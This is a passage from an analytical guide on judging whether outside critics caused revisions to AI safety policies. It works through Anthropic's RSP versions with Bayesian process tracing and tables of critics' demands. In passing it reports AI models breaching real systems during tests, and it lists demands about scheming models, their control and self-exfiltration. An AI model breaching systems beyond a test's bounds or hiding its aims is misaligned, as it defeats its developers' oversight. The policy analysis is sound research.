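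The chance of an objection in a random month is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the chance of both an objection and a revision is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.054. The developer therefore starts a revision in 0.054 / 0.27, or 20%, of the months with an objection, compared with about 5.6% of the months without one. Revisions are about three and a half times as common in months when critics object, even though nobody at the company takes the objections into account.

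The illusion disappears if we compare only months with incidents, because the developer then revises its policy half the time whether or not critics object. Real incidents are too rare and too different for this comparison. In a single case, it helps to look for critiques from before the event, since the event can't have caused them. ailabwatch's objections of April 2025 pass this check, but Not For Private Gain's September update doesn't. Crediting a critique from after the event requires more distinctive evidence, such as a proposal that the event did not make obvious.

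A critique prompted by an incident can still cause a policy change. OpenAI might have repaired its test systems quietly and left its policy alone if nobody had objected to the breach. In that case, the breach would have caused the objections and the objections would have caused the revision, so the critics would deserve credit. The timing of OpenAI's decisions can help show whether this happened. Any measure it decided on before 21 July, when the public learned of the breach, can't have been a response to public criticism of it. Criticism could have influenced a decision made in August, and messages about how the company should respond to its critics would strengthen that explanation.

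Events at one company can also affect another. Axios reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. If Anthropic adds stricter rules on test environments to the RSP, it could be responding to its own incidents, to OpenAI's example, or to people who criticised either company. Most of those critics would have a weak claim to have influenced the change. But a critic who had written to Anthropic in July and persuaded it to search its old tests for similar breaches would have helped cause the discovery and any rule that resulted.

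## Weighing the evidence in one case

After checking dates, credits, wording, testimony and rival explanations, an investigator usually has some evidence for an attribution claim and some against it. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 2 April 2026, is a typical case. Anthropic credited readers for part of the revision on its web page but not in the changelog. The best-known critics had not published the objection that the main edit addresses, and the company had its own reasons to make that edit. Process tracing is a way to weigh such mixed evidence, and this revision is small enough to work through in full.

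### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of tests that evidence can provide, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that shifts the odds slightly in either direction. If a company edits a clause a few weeks after someone criticises it, the critic's claim to have influenced the edit becomes a little more likely, while a two-year wait makes it a little less likely.

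A claim that a critique led to a change must pass a *hoop test*, which requires that the critique reached somebody at the company before the text was final. A critique that passes is only a possible cause, as is every other critique that arrived in time.

A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false, such as a drafter's message telling a colleague, "Smith is right about clause 4, let's fix it". Not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim, because many drafters never write such a message and outsiders rarely see the ones that exist.

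A *doubly decisive* test can either establish a claim or rule it out, depending on the result. A complete edit history would establish the claim if it showed that a clause stayed the same until a drafter pasted the critic's paragraph into the margin, and that nobody else had complained about the clause. It would rule the claim out if it showed that the edit came before the critique. Outsiders almost never see such a record. METR's 2025 exchange with Anthropic about its models' written reasoning comes close, since it includes Anthropic's first answer, METR's question and the correction.

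The percentages in this table are invented, but they show how the tests differ.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Effect on the odds if found | Effect if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | × 2 | × 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.5% | × 40 | × 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | × 95 | × 0.05 |

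Evidence can fall anywhere between these types. For example, requiring that a critique came out before a policy took effect is a fairly loose hoop test, while requiring that it reached a drafter before the board approved the text is a much tighter one.

### From tests to odds

The multipliers in the table are likelihood ratios, and Bayes' rule says how to use them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

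The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the investigator considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If a claim starts at 1:4 and the investigator finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, the odds become 8:4, or 2:1. Odds of *a*:*b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*), so the claim's probability has risen from 20% to about 67%.

We can multiply the ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose a company credits a critic on its website, and this credit has a ratio of 10. An employee who has read the website then repeats the credit on a podcast. The employee would have said the same thing whether or not the critic deserved the credit, so the podcast statement has a ratio of about 1. Counting it as another 10 would raise the odds from 6:1 to 60:1, and the probability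 from 86% to 98%, with no new information.

The safe method is to take the evidence in order and estimate how likely each piece is, given the pieces already counted, if the claim is true and if it is false. For two pieces of evidence, the second likelihood ratio is P(E₂ | claim true, E₁) divided by P(E₂ | claim false, E₁). This matters a lot for safety documents because a company's announcement, changelog and staff posts often come from the same few people in the same week.

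### Explanations that can both be true

Bayes' rule in this form compares a claim with its negation. The political scientist Sherry Zaks warns against putting a rival explanation in place of the negation, because explanations in social science seldom exclude one another. Zaks recommends working out how two explanations are related before using evidence for one against the other. For example, signs that staff were involved in an edit are not always evidence against the claim that readers prompted it.

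Some explanations of a revision exclude each other. If the revised sentence was final in February, an email from March didn't cause it. Others can be true together, as when a reader and an employee notice the same fault in the same week. One explanation can also be part of another. A reader's email, for example, usually has an effect only if employees discuss it, so a record of a staff discussion is what one would expect if the reader's claim were true.

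To apply Bayes' rule properly, the investigator can consider four mutually exclusive possibilities: outside readers contributed to the edit, staff noticed the fault by themselves, both happened, or neither did. The claim that readers contributed covers the first and third. Evidence that staff noticed the fault by themselves counts against this claim only if it makes the readers' involvement less likely, and it may do so only slightly or not at all.

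### What Anthropic changed in version 3.1

The main edit in version 3.1 concerns the threshold for automated AI research. If a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic may have to arrange an external review or delay development.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". *Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two routes. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with what it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". This second route also requires it to be plausible that automation accounts for much of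 the doubling and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in a footnote. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the yearly "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold scaleup, rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic adds that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

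The two readings differ widely in practice. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's overall research and development would run twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Computing power is the other main input, and AI tools don't supply more of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, estimated that a fourfold speedup in researchers' labour would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

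If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' speed, METR's guess implies that doubling researchers' productivity makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and Redwood's estimate implies about 1.3 times. The two organisations measure researchers' speed somewhat differently. On Redwood's figures, researchers would have to work about 5.6 times as fast to double progress. A model could therefore pass the threshold on one reading and fall far short of it on the other.

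Anthropic described these edits differently in two places. On its web page, it listed two clarifications, one of the threshold and one of its freedom to pause, and wrote that neither significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it listed a third point, about how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. It called the changes mostly clarifications there, but said the new threshold "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

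The changelog is more accurate. Anthropic clarified what has to double and also changed the baseline for the current pace. Version 3.0 used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, while version 3.1 used an estimate of what the pace would be now without AI's help. The next table shows the effect in three hypothetical cases. It sets average annual progress from 2018 to 2024 at 1 and the fastest sustained pace without AI's help at 1.2. All three cases assume that automation accounts for the difference AI makes and that the trend may lead to further acceleration. The last column is for version 3.4, from July.

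| Case | Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Crossed under 3.0? | Under 3.1? | Under 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up normal progress | 1.0 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI only makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | Yes | No |
| Larger budgets explain most of the speed-up | 1.5 | 2.1 | Arguably | No | No |

The versions give different results in two of the three cases, so the new baseline is a substantive edit, even though the rest of the change may be a clarification.

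Anthropic also made a change that it listed in neither place. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover a model used only inside the company if it could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". In version 3.1, the comparison is with models that an earlier Risk Report covered. Anthropic might report on one dangerous internal model and then start using another that is equally dangerous. A Risk Report would have to cover the second model under the old wording, as long as the public models were safer, but not necessarily under the new wording. Anthropic presumably counted this change among its "minor edits for style or clarity".

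Anthropic credits readers for only some of these edits. On the web page, it says they noticed two unclear passages, and it gives the confusion between progress and productivity as its example. It credits nobody for the new baseline, the staff-replacement route, the point about internal feedback or the scope of Risk Reports.

### Who noticed the ambiguity?

Anthropic didn't name the readers or say that they were outsiders, and employees read the policy too. A natural next step is to look for someone who publicly pointed out the two interpretations before 2 April.

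Williams and Freund are obvious candidates because they published a close reading of version 3.0 by 17 March, but they quoted the old threshold without calling it ambiguous. They noted that Anthropic had used the same test for the higher of its two earlier research thresholds. If they had noticed that the sentence had two meanings, that passage would have been the place to say so.

The most detailed public critique, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, goes through the new policy almost line by line, but its page shows no date. Mowshowitz mentions an earlier post from "Wednesday", and somebody commented on the critique at 2:50 UTC on 4 April, when it was still the evening of 3 April in the United States. If he meant Wednesday 1 April, the critique came out between 2 and 4 April, most likely on Friday the 3rd, but he could have meant the Wednesday a week earlier.

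If the date is right, the critique fails the hoop test by a day, and by more in practice because the board had to approve the text before it took effect. Someone who compared only the wording might have credited Mowshowitz with one of the changes. He worried that Anthropic had given up the means to pause, so that a pause "won't even be considered". In version 3.1, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments didn't cover.

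An earlier draft or a private conversation could still have reached Anthropic in time. Mowshowitz writes that "this month" had revealed a danger in giving the government a veto over AI models. He may mean the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in March, in which case he wrote at least that part before April. The first of his two posts, which discussed Anthropic's broken commitments, would have come out one day before version 3.1 took effect if the Wednesday in question was 1 April, which is almost certainly too late as well.

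For the threshold, the exact date hardly matters. Mowshowitz took the old wording to mean "a 100% speedup" and then asked AI models how much they would have sped up past progress. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated about 9% and GPT-5.4 Pro about 30%, and he expected the true figure to be higher. He didn't mention that the wording could also be read another way. He asked for another threshold below this one, but Anthropic had already written in version 3.0 that adding earlier thresholds might be sensible.

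The comments below Karnofsky's post on the release, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, are more promising as a source for the pause passage. One commenter asked whether Anthropic would go ahead "regardless of risk profile" and never pause alone. Another, who said they didn't speak for the company, answered that it might well pause in some scenarios. Karnofsky led the drafting and replied to several comments, so he probably saw the questions. But he had already written in the post that pausing alone "may turn out to be a good idea in the future", so he didn't get that view from the commenters, though they may have shown him that the policy didn't make it clear.

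The comments are mostly about pausing, security and broken promises, and none seems to mention the difference between progress and productivity. No known public post from before 2 April spells out the two readings. A thorough search would have to include social media, podcasts and newsletters, and the readers may have sent an email instead of posting publicly.

METR could plausibly have sent the critique. In March it was reviewing the automated research section of Anthropic's Risk Report, and it sent the company its disagreements eight days before version 3.1 took effect. That review required knowing what the threshold means. However, METR's known objections were about a staff survey on a lower threshold, and there is no public sign that it raised this ambiguity.

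Comments that people made on previews of version 3.0 are less likely to be the readers' remarks Anthropic described, because Anthropic dated those remarks to after the release.

Staff could also have found the problem and written the version 3.1 footnote without help, simply by comparing version 3.0 with the October 2024 policy. As quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the earlier policy set the same threshold at one year's growth in "effective training compute" equal to two average years' growth. That definition couldn't be mistaken for one about researchers' productivity. Anthropic's drafters left out the part about compute in version 3.0, which created the ambiguity, and brought the idea back in the footnote.

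Anthropic also had a practical reason to settle the question that spring. Outsiders were soon discussing whether its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive. A gain that large would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading, but probably not on the reading Anthropic chose. In the Mythos system card, the company put its overall speed-up "well short of" a doubling, and METR pointed out that researchers could still be more than twice as productive. If staff were already preparing that assessment in March, they needed a precise definition whether or not any reader complained.

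### The odds for version 3.1

The claim to test is that at least one reader outside Anthropic contributed to the clarification that the threshold is about progress and not productivity. The figures that follow are illustrative, and someone who knows the company well could defend different ones. Writing them down lets others see where they disagree.

Suppose that outside readers prompt one in three small corrections of this kind, which makes the prior odds 1:2.

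| Evidence | Chance if outside readers contributed | Chance if they didn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its web page, Anthropic credits "readers" | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Anthropic fixes a double meaning 37 days after publishing it | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| In the changelog, Anthropic mentions discussion but no readers | 64% | 80% | 0.8 |

The credit deserves the largest ratio because it is specific and Anthropic doesn't routinely credit readers; it credited nobody for versions 3.2 and 3.3. The ratio is no larger than 10 because "readers" could mean employees, and a company loses nothing by thanking readers for spotting an unclear sentence.

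By itself, the speed of the correction is very weak evidence that the critique prompted it, because Anthropic was issuing a new version about once a month. Most of the 1.5 comes from the kind of fault, an ambiguity. Drafters know what they meant, so they easily overlook a second meaning that new readers are more likely to see.

The changelog counts slightly against the claim. It would count for more if "further discussion" ruled out a reader's remark, but a reader's remark is a common reason for staff to discuss something. This is an example of Zaks's point, and ignoring it could easily turn a ratio of 0.8 into 0.2. The ratio also depends on the web page, since the same people may have written both. Once Anthropic has credited readers in one, their absence from the other is not very informative.

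Multiplying everything gives odds of 1/2 × 10 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 6:1, a probability of about 86%. A sceptic who believes that staff find nearly all such faults themselves might start from prior odds of 1:10. The same evidence then gives odds of 1.2:1, or about 55%.

The result also depends heavily on how readily one thinks companies give credit. This table keeps the ratios of 1.5 and 0.8 and varies the other two figures.

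| Ratio for the credit to readers | Result with prior odds of 1:2 | Result with prior odds of 1:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Anthropic gives credit freely) | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 86% | 55% |
| 30 (Anthropic gives credit only when it is due) | 95% | 78% |

Two reasonable people could reach estimates of 26% and 95% from the same documents. They would make more progress by studying how Anthropic has credited people in the past, and checking some of those credits with the people named, than by arguing about version 3.1.

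The 86% applies only to the clarification. For the new baseline, there is no credit to count, and the argument about double meanings doesn't apply because the old baseline had only one meaning. The only remaining evidence is the ratio of 0.8 from the changelog, which changes prior odds of 1:2 to 2:5, or about 29%. Prior odds of 1:10 would give about 7%. A critic who says that readers "got the threshold rewritten" would be applying the evidence for the clarification to the more important edit.

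The chance that outside readers made a difference is lower than the 86% chance that they contributed. Even if they contributed, Anthropic might have made the same correction by 2 April without them, because staff had the 2024 wording at hand and perhaps a new model to assess. If the chance of that is one half, the probability that the text would have been different without outside readers is 0.86 × 0.5, or 43%.

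### From "readers" to a named critic

Any particular critic is much less likely to have contributed. Suppose thirty outsiders read version 3.0 closely enough to notice the problem, and that if outsiders did contribute, three of them told Anthropic about it. With nothing else to distinguish them, each of the thirty would then have a 10% chance of being one of the three. Multiplying that by the 86% chance that outsiders contributed gives each critic a chance of just under 9%.

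Evidence about a particular critic can raise or lower this figure. The ratios in the next table are again illustrative. The row on pausing assumes that the clarification about pausing also starts at 86%.

| Candidate | Passage | What is known | Ratio | Chance of having contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any close reader | Threshold | Nothing specific | 1 | 9% |
| Williams and Freund | Threshold | Quoted it without objecting | 0.2 | 2% |
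| Williams and Freund | Pausing | Published the same doubt by 17 March | 4 | 27% |
| METR | Threshold | Was reviewing Anthropic's report on the subject and in direct contact | 5 | 32% |
| Mowshowitz's detailed critique | Either | Apparently came out on 3 April | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The evidence that Williams and Freund had an influence is much stronger for one passage than for the other, so "Williams and Freund influenced version 3.1" is too vague to assign a probability to. Even METR, the strongest candidate for influencing the threshold, probably did not contribute to it.

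These chances also have to be consistent with one another. An 86% chance of three contributors gives an average of about 2.6, so the thirty readers' chances should add up to about 2.6. If METR's goes up to 32%, the others' must come down a little. Five critics who each claim to be 80% sure that they prompted the clarification can't all be right, unless more people wrote to Anthropic than the example assumes.

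Suppose METR had an email from mid-March that laid out the two readings, with a reply from a drafter promising to fix the sentence. That would be a smoking gun. With a likelihood ratio of 50, it would raise METR's probability that its critique caused the edit from 9%, the same as an ordinary reader's, to about 82%. A critic who believes they caused an edit should therefore look for such an email before claiming credit publicly.

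The email would still not show that the edit depended on METR, because other readers may have sent the same complaint.

### The threshold changes again in version 3.4

Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July, 97 days after version 3.1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

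The July revision fixes a problem that Anthropic introduced in April. Under version 3.1, AI could cross the threshold merely by making up for a slowdown, as in the second case in the table of thresholds. Version 3.0 didn't have this problem because it compared the current pace with a fixed period in the past. Any critic who prompted the July edit must therefore have raised the issue after 2 April or in response to a draft. This hoop test rules out everything that critics published about the threshold in February and March.

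METR's note on researchers' productivity has the same date as version 3.4, so its publication can't have prompted the edit either. METR could have discussed the subject with Anthropic earlier, but the note is about measuring how much AI speeds up research, which is a different problem from a slowdown in overall progress.

Anthropic attributed the July edit to issues that had "come up in discussion", without mentioning readers. It had credited readers in April, so the omission is weak evidence against outside influence. If the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, the chance that outsiders contributed is about 26% with prior odds of 1:2 and about 7% with prior odds of 1:10.

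In the July changelog, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which suggests that staff kept having trouble applying it. If they were already having trouble in March, they were more likely to have clarified it in April without hearing from readers. Raising the chance that they would have done so from 50% to 70% lowers the probability that readers made a difference to the April revision from 43% to 26%. It hardly affects the probability that readers contributed, because staff can struggle with a definition and still learn something from an email.

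The readers' clarification at least lasted. In version 3.4, Anthropic kept the footnote that separates progress from productivity, but combined the baseline introduced alongside it with another baseline.

Another part of the April edit mattered more than either. Version 3.0 was about what a model "could" do, but since version 3.1 the threshold has also covered a doubling that Anthropic only expects. In the prospectus amendment of 10 November that Zinner quotes, Anthropic based its determination that it had met the threshold on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. No outsider has been credited with the new wording in version 3.1, and Anthropic didn't need one to suggest it, because its October 2024 policy had already covered progress that it "observed or projected".

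## Comparing many critiques with many revisions

The odds for version 3.1 started from a guess that outside readers prompt one in three small corrections. Measuring the actual rate requires comparing many critiques with many revisions, including critiques that led to no change. Critics seldom publicise those, so looking only at the successes makes critics seem more influential than they are.

When critics make many demands and developers make many edits, some will match even if nobody at the company reads the critics. Suppose critics make 40 demands after a new version comes out, and the company would have met 10% of them anyway. On average, four demands would be met without any influence from critics. The chance of at least one being met is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98%. If ten critics made four of these demands each, an average of three or four critics would see at least one of their demands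 met.

Now suppose the next version meets eight of the 40 demands. Luck alone would produce eight or more matches only about 4% of the time, so the critics probably had some effect. If *m* is the share of demands that the company met and *b* is the share it would have met anyway, then the critics caused it to meet (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of the demands it would otherwise not have met. With *m* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.1, that is 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%, which is four demands out of 36. The count doesn't show which four of the eight matches these were. And if *b* was really 20%, eight matches is the number expected from luck alone.

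The base rate *b* also rises with each new version. If each version meets 3% of the outstanding demands by chance, the total is about 9% after three versions and 19% after seven. Anthropic has published seven versions since RSP 2.0, so a critic who made many demands of that document can expect at least one to have been met by chance.

### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists face the same problem when they try to measure lobbyists' influence. Dür (2008) reviewed research on interest groups in the European Union and distinguished three approaches: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment.

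Process tracing takes a lot of work and inside evidence for each case. It rarely covers enough cases to show how often critics succeed.

*Attributed influence* means asking the people involved who had influence. A survey can cover dozens of critics in a few weeks, but it measures reputation as much as influence. Critics who need donors have a reason to exaggerate their influence, drafters may prefer to claim the ideas as their own, and both tend to name organisations they have heard of.

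*Preference attainment* compares what each group wanted with what it got. The method works for hundreds of demands and detects influence through unobserved channels. But it counts every coincidental match as a success. It also assumes that critics want exactly what they ask for, although a critic may ask for monthly audits hoping to get annual ones.

Dür found shortcomings in all three methods but thought researchers shouldn't exaggerate the difficulty of measuring influence. He recommended combining methods and collecting more data. For safety documents, that could mean using preference attainment to estimate how often revisions match what critics wanted, then tracing how a few of those revisions came about.

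Preference attainment also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that estimates of success change when they account for the *reversion point*, the policy that would apply if nothing new passed. Anthropic's rule that non-disparagement agreements must not stop staff from raising safety concerns has the same wording in RSP 2.0 and 3.0. If a critic had asked Anthropic to keep the rule, a measure of the distance between demand and outcome would record a complete success. Measured from the reversion point, the critic would have gained nothing, because the old text would have stayed in force anyway.

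### What studies of US regulations can do

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a draft, take written comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Researchers can therefore compare the draft, the comments and the final rule.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes made to more than 30 draft rules from 1994 to 2001. They coded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the draft contained, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew with business's share of the comments. Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) covered eleven rules at three agencies and found no undue influence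 by business.

These studies measure the direction in which rules change, so they can't show that a particular letter changed a particular clause. An agency might also publish a draft that is stricter than the rule it wants, expecting business to complain, and then soften it to that rule. The comments would appear to have caused a change that the agency had already planned.

Even so, researchers who study safety documents would be glad to have such data. A draft regulation shows what an agency was prepared to do shortly before it read the comments. Critics of the RSP, however, usually comment on a finished version, and the next version may reflect months of test results, staff turnover and competition as well as the critics' comments.

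Safety documents also have no public file of comments. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic invited suggestions by email, and it had privately asked the American and British AI Safety Institutes for feedback on how it assesses its models. Outsiders can't read what anyone sent, so they may credit one blogger with a demand that a government institute also made, or miss that several people asked for an edit. Since Anthropic has no duty to reply to critics, its silence about a demand could mean that it said no, hasn't decided or never saw it.

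### A design for safety documents

The following design is a workable substitute.

1. Choose the critiques by a fixed rule, such as every public post on a version within 60 days of its release.
2. List every demand in them before looking at later versions. Merge duplicates, and leave out demands so vague that almost any edit would satisfy them.
3. Decide in advance which later versions count.
4. Write control demands that nobody made publicly. People who know the field but haven't read the critiques or the later versions can suggest improvements to the old text, and the investigator then removes any that a critic also made.
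5. Mix the two lists and give them to two coders who don't know which demands are real. For each version, they record whether the company met the demand, partly met it, changed nothing or moved away from it.
6. Record explicit refusals separately, with the company's reasons.
7. Compare the results for real and control demands.

Two coders will sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is the share of codes on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. If they agree on 80% and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.67, which is respectable for judgments of this kind.

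The control demands supply the base rate, but it is probably too low. Critics tend to ask for obvious improvements, which the company's own staff are also likely to think of, while the people writing control demands can use only what is left after the investigator has removed the obvious ones. One remedy is to have both coders rate how obvious each demand is and compare only demands with similar ratings.

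### The fate of eighteen demands on RSP 2.0

RSP 2.0 came out on 15 October 2024 and drew detailed criticism within days. The most thorough list is in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments. Others added demands in the comments on that post and on Anthropic's announcement on the same forum. One comment quotes SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, as calling the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one.

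Some of this criticism has to be removed before the coding starts. Stein-Perlman withdrew an accusation that Anthropic had misdescribed one of its thresholds. He also stopped asking for concrete security commitments after another commenter persuaded him that nobody yet knew which measures would be best. A complaint that the policy wasn't "portable" enough for other companies to adopt is too vague to code. That leaves eighteen demands, some of which the critics only implied by objecting to a change. "Competitor exit" in the table refers to the footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

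| Demand | Critic | By version 2.2 (May 2025) | In version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise full tests at least every six months | Stein-Perlman | No change | Partly met |
| Have outsiders audit the main safety decisions | Stein-Perlman | No change | Partly met |
| Promise more on outside testing of models | Stein-Perlman, a METR commenter | No change | No change |
| Cover scheming models and how to control them | Stein-Perlman | Partly met | Met |
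| Cover models that copy themselves out of the company | Stein-Perlman | No change | No change |
| Competitor exit: separate trailing the leaders from trying to win | Stein-Perlman | No change | Partly met |
| Competitor exit: weigh total risk, not just Anthropic's share | Stein-Perlman | No change | Partly met |
| Competitor exit: warn the public in stark terms | Stein-Perlman | No change | Partly met |
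| Give up non-disparagement clauses altogether | Stein-Perlman | No change | No change |
| Allow for slowing trends in the baseline for AI progress | Stein-Perlman | No change | No change |
| Let the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide on safeguards | Commenter | No change | Partly met |
| Give the Responsible Scaling Officer a fixed term and protection from dismissal | Commenter | No change | No change |
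| Define the next safety level before reaching the current one | Commenter | Moved away | Moved away |
| Restore autonomous replication as a trigger for safeguards | Commenter | No change | Moved away |
| Tighten the rules on temporary substitutes for required safeguards | Commenter | No change | Moved away |
| Specify security audits more precisely | Commenter | No change | Moved away |
| Fix thresholds and tests in advance | SaferAI, a commenter | No change | Moved away |
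| Fix the required safeguards in detail | SaferAI | Mixed | Moved away |

These judgments illustrate the method but don't measure influence, because a single coder made them already knowing the outcomes, and there were no control demands for comparison. Another coder could reasonably disagree with several of them. For example, "partly met" may be too generous a rating for the approval requirement in version 3.0, because Anthropic required the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report only if the company relied heavily on the argument that its models add little to a risk others already pose.

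By version 3.0, Anthropic had met one of the eighteen demands, partly met six, made no change on five and moved away from six. A critic could truthfully report progress on seven demands, and an opponent could report that Anthropic went backwards on six. This nearly even split is about what one would expect if Anthropic had rewritten the document without paying attention to the critics.

The two earlier versions are more informative because they came out sooner and changed less, and neither changed anything on fifteen of the demands. In RSP 2.0, for example, Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since its last full tests. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if it checked every two months, one check could fall at 5.5 months and the next at 7.5, so the tests could start late. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already promised tests at least every six months,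 and Stein-Perlman invited the company to say so directly. The request had reached an employee and would have been very easy to grant, yet Anthropic kept "routinely" in version 2.1, more than five months later. Given that history, Stein-Perlman's request is unlikely to be why Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months in version 3.0.

The one demand in the table that Anthropic fully met is also weak evidence of influence, because the company had announced the change before anyone asked for it. Stein-Perlman complained that RSP 2.0 did not address scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. In version 2.1, Anthropic spelled out the argument it would have to make about misaligned goals, and in version 3.0 it added the threshold for sabotage. But Anthropic had already written in RSP 2.0 that it expected to refine the policy for the risk that an AI "attempts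 to subvert the goals of its operators", and had promised to specify the argument about misaligned goals more precisely later.

Auditing is a better candidate for influence because Anthropic's position changed. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee wrote that no third party could currently perform such an audit and called it a "fabricated option". A commenter from METR disagreed, saying that companies' willingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. Sixteen months later, Anthropic introduced external review of some Risk Reports. It still noted that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this, but now treated that as a reason to experiment. Much else had happened by then, including METR's review of the pilot sabotage report, so the exchange in the comments may have contributed little.

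The METR commenter had also suggested embedding a METR employee at a company to observe its processes. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. That may be the closest match to any suggestion in the discussion, but comparing versions of the policy would miss it because it was a change in practice.

### Demands that Anthropic moved away from

Most of the six reversals follow from one decision by Anthropic to stop setting levels and their required safeguards in advance. The clearest numerical example is the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic estimated that computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after training were worth a further threefold, for a combined growth of about 35-fold a year. It set the threshold at two years' growth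 in one, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²). In version 3.0, it kept the standard of two years' progress in one but deleted the numbers.

SaferAI had wanted more precision of this kind, but Stein-Perlman had listed several problems with the figure, including that nobody can measure the underlying quantity directly and that the estimate for improvements after training might be too high. If his objections had any effect, they may have helped remove a number that SaferAI would have wanted to keep.

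Only one reversal came with an explicit refusal. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. This is the nearest thing in the record to an agency's reply to a comment, although Anthropic didn't mention any critic. The same version defined two thresholds that would call for safeguards above the current level, so a coder who gave more weight to the substance than to the promise might have chosen "partly met".

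Version 2.2 is rated "mixed" because SaferAI had complained that the policy was both weaker and vaguer, and one edit made part of it clearer but weaker. Anthropic's new footnote defined which insiders its security standard had to stop, which the old one had not done, but it excluded everyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

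### What a larger study would need

Anthropic also tightened rules that nobody in this sample had asked it to tighten. In version 3.0, it let staff report violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised the board quarterly updates on such reports, and gave regular-clearance staff unredacted Risk Reports instead of the summaries they used to receive. Someone may have requested these changes privately, but they still suggest that the base rate for sensible demands about governance is well above zero.

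Eighteen demands are far too few to detect a modest effect. If Anthropic at least partly met 39% of critics' demands, as in the table, and 25% of control demands, a study would need about 170 demands of each kind to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. It would need even more because demands are not independent, as the reversals show. No single version of a policy attracts that many distinct demands, so researchers would have to pool demands from several companies and years.

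They would also have to stick to the window they chose at the start. In a footnote to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman suggested that growth without AI's help might fall below the 2018–2024 average, which would make the old baseline too high. The table records no change on this point because Anthropic adopted almost exactly this idea five weeks after the window closed, with the new baseline in version 3.1.

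This makes Stein-Perlman the earliest known public source for an edit that Anthropic did not credit to anyone. But he raised the point tentatively, almost eighteen months before the edit. Anthropic did not change the baseline in three intervening versions, and its staff had their own reasons to rethink the threshold that spring. A study that extended its time window to include this match would also have to extend it for the control demands.

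## Checking claims of credit made after the fact

People usually claim credit for a revision months later, in a grant application, an annual report or a company announcement. They often know more than outsiders about what happened, but most of them also gain if readers believe them.

### Why people claim credit or decline it

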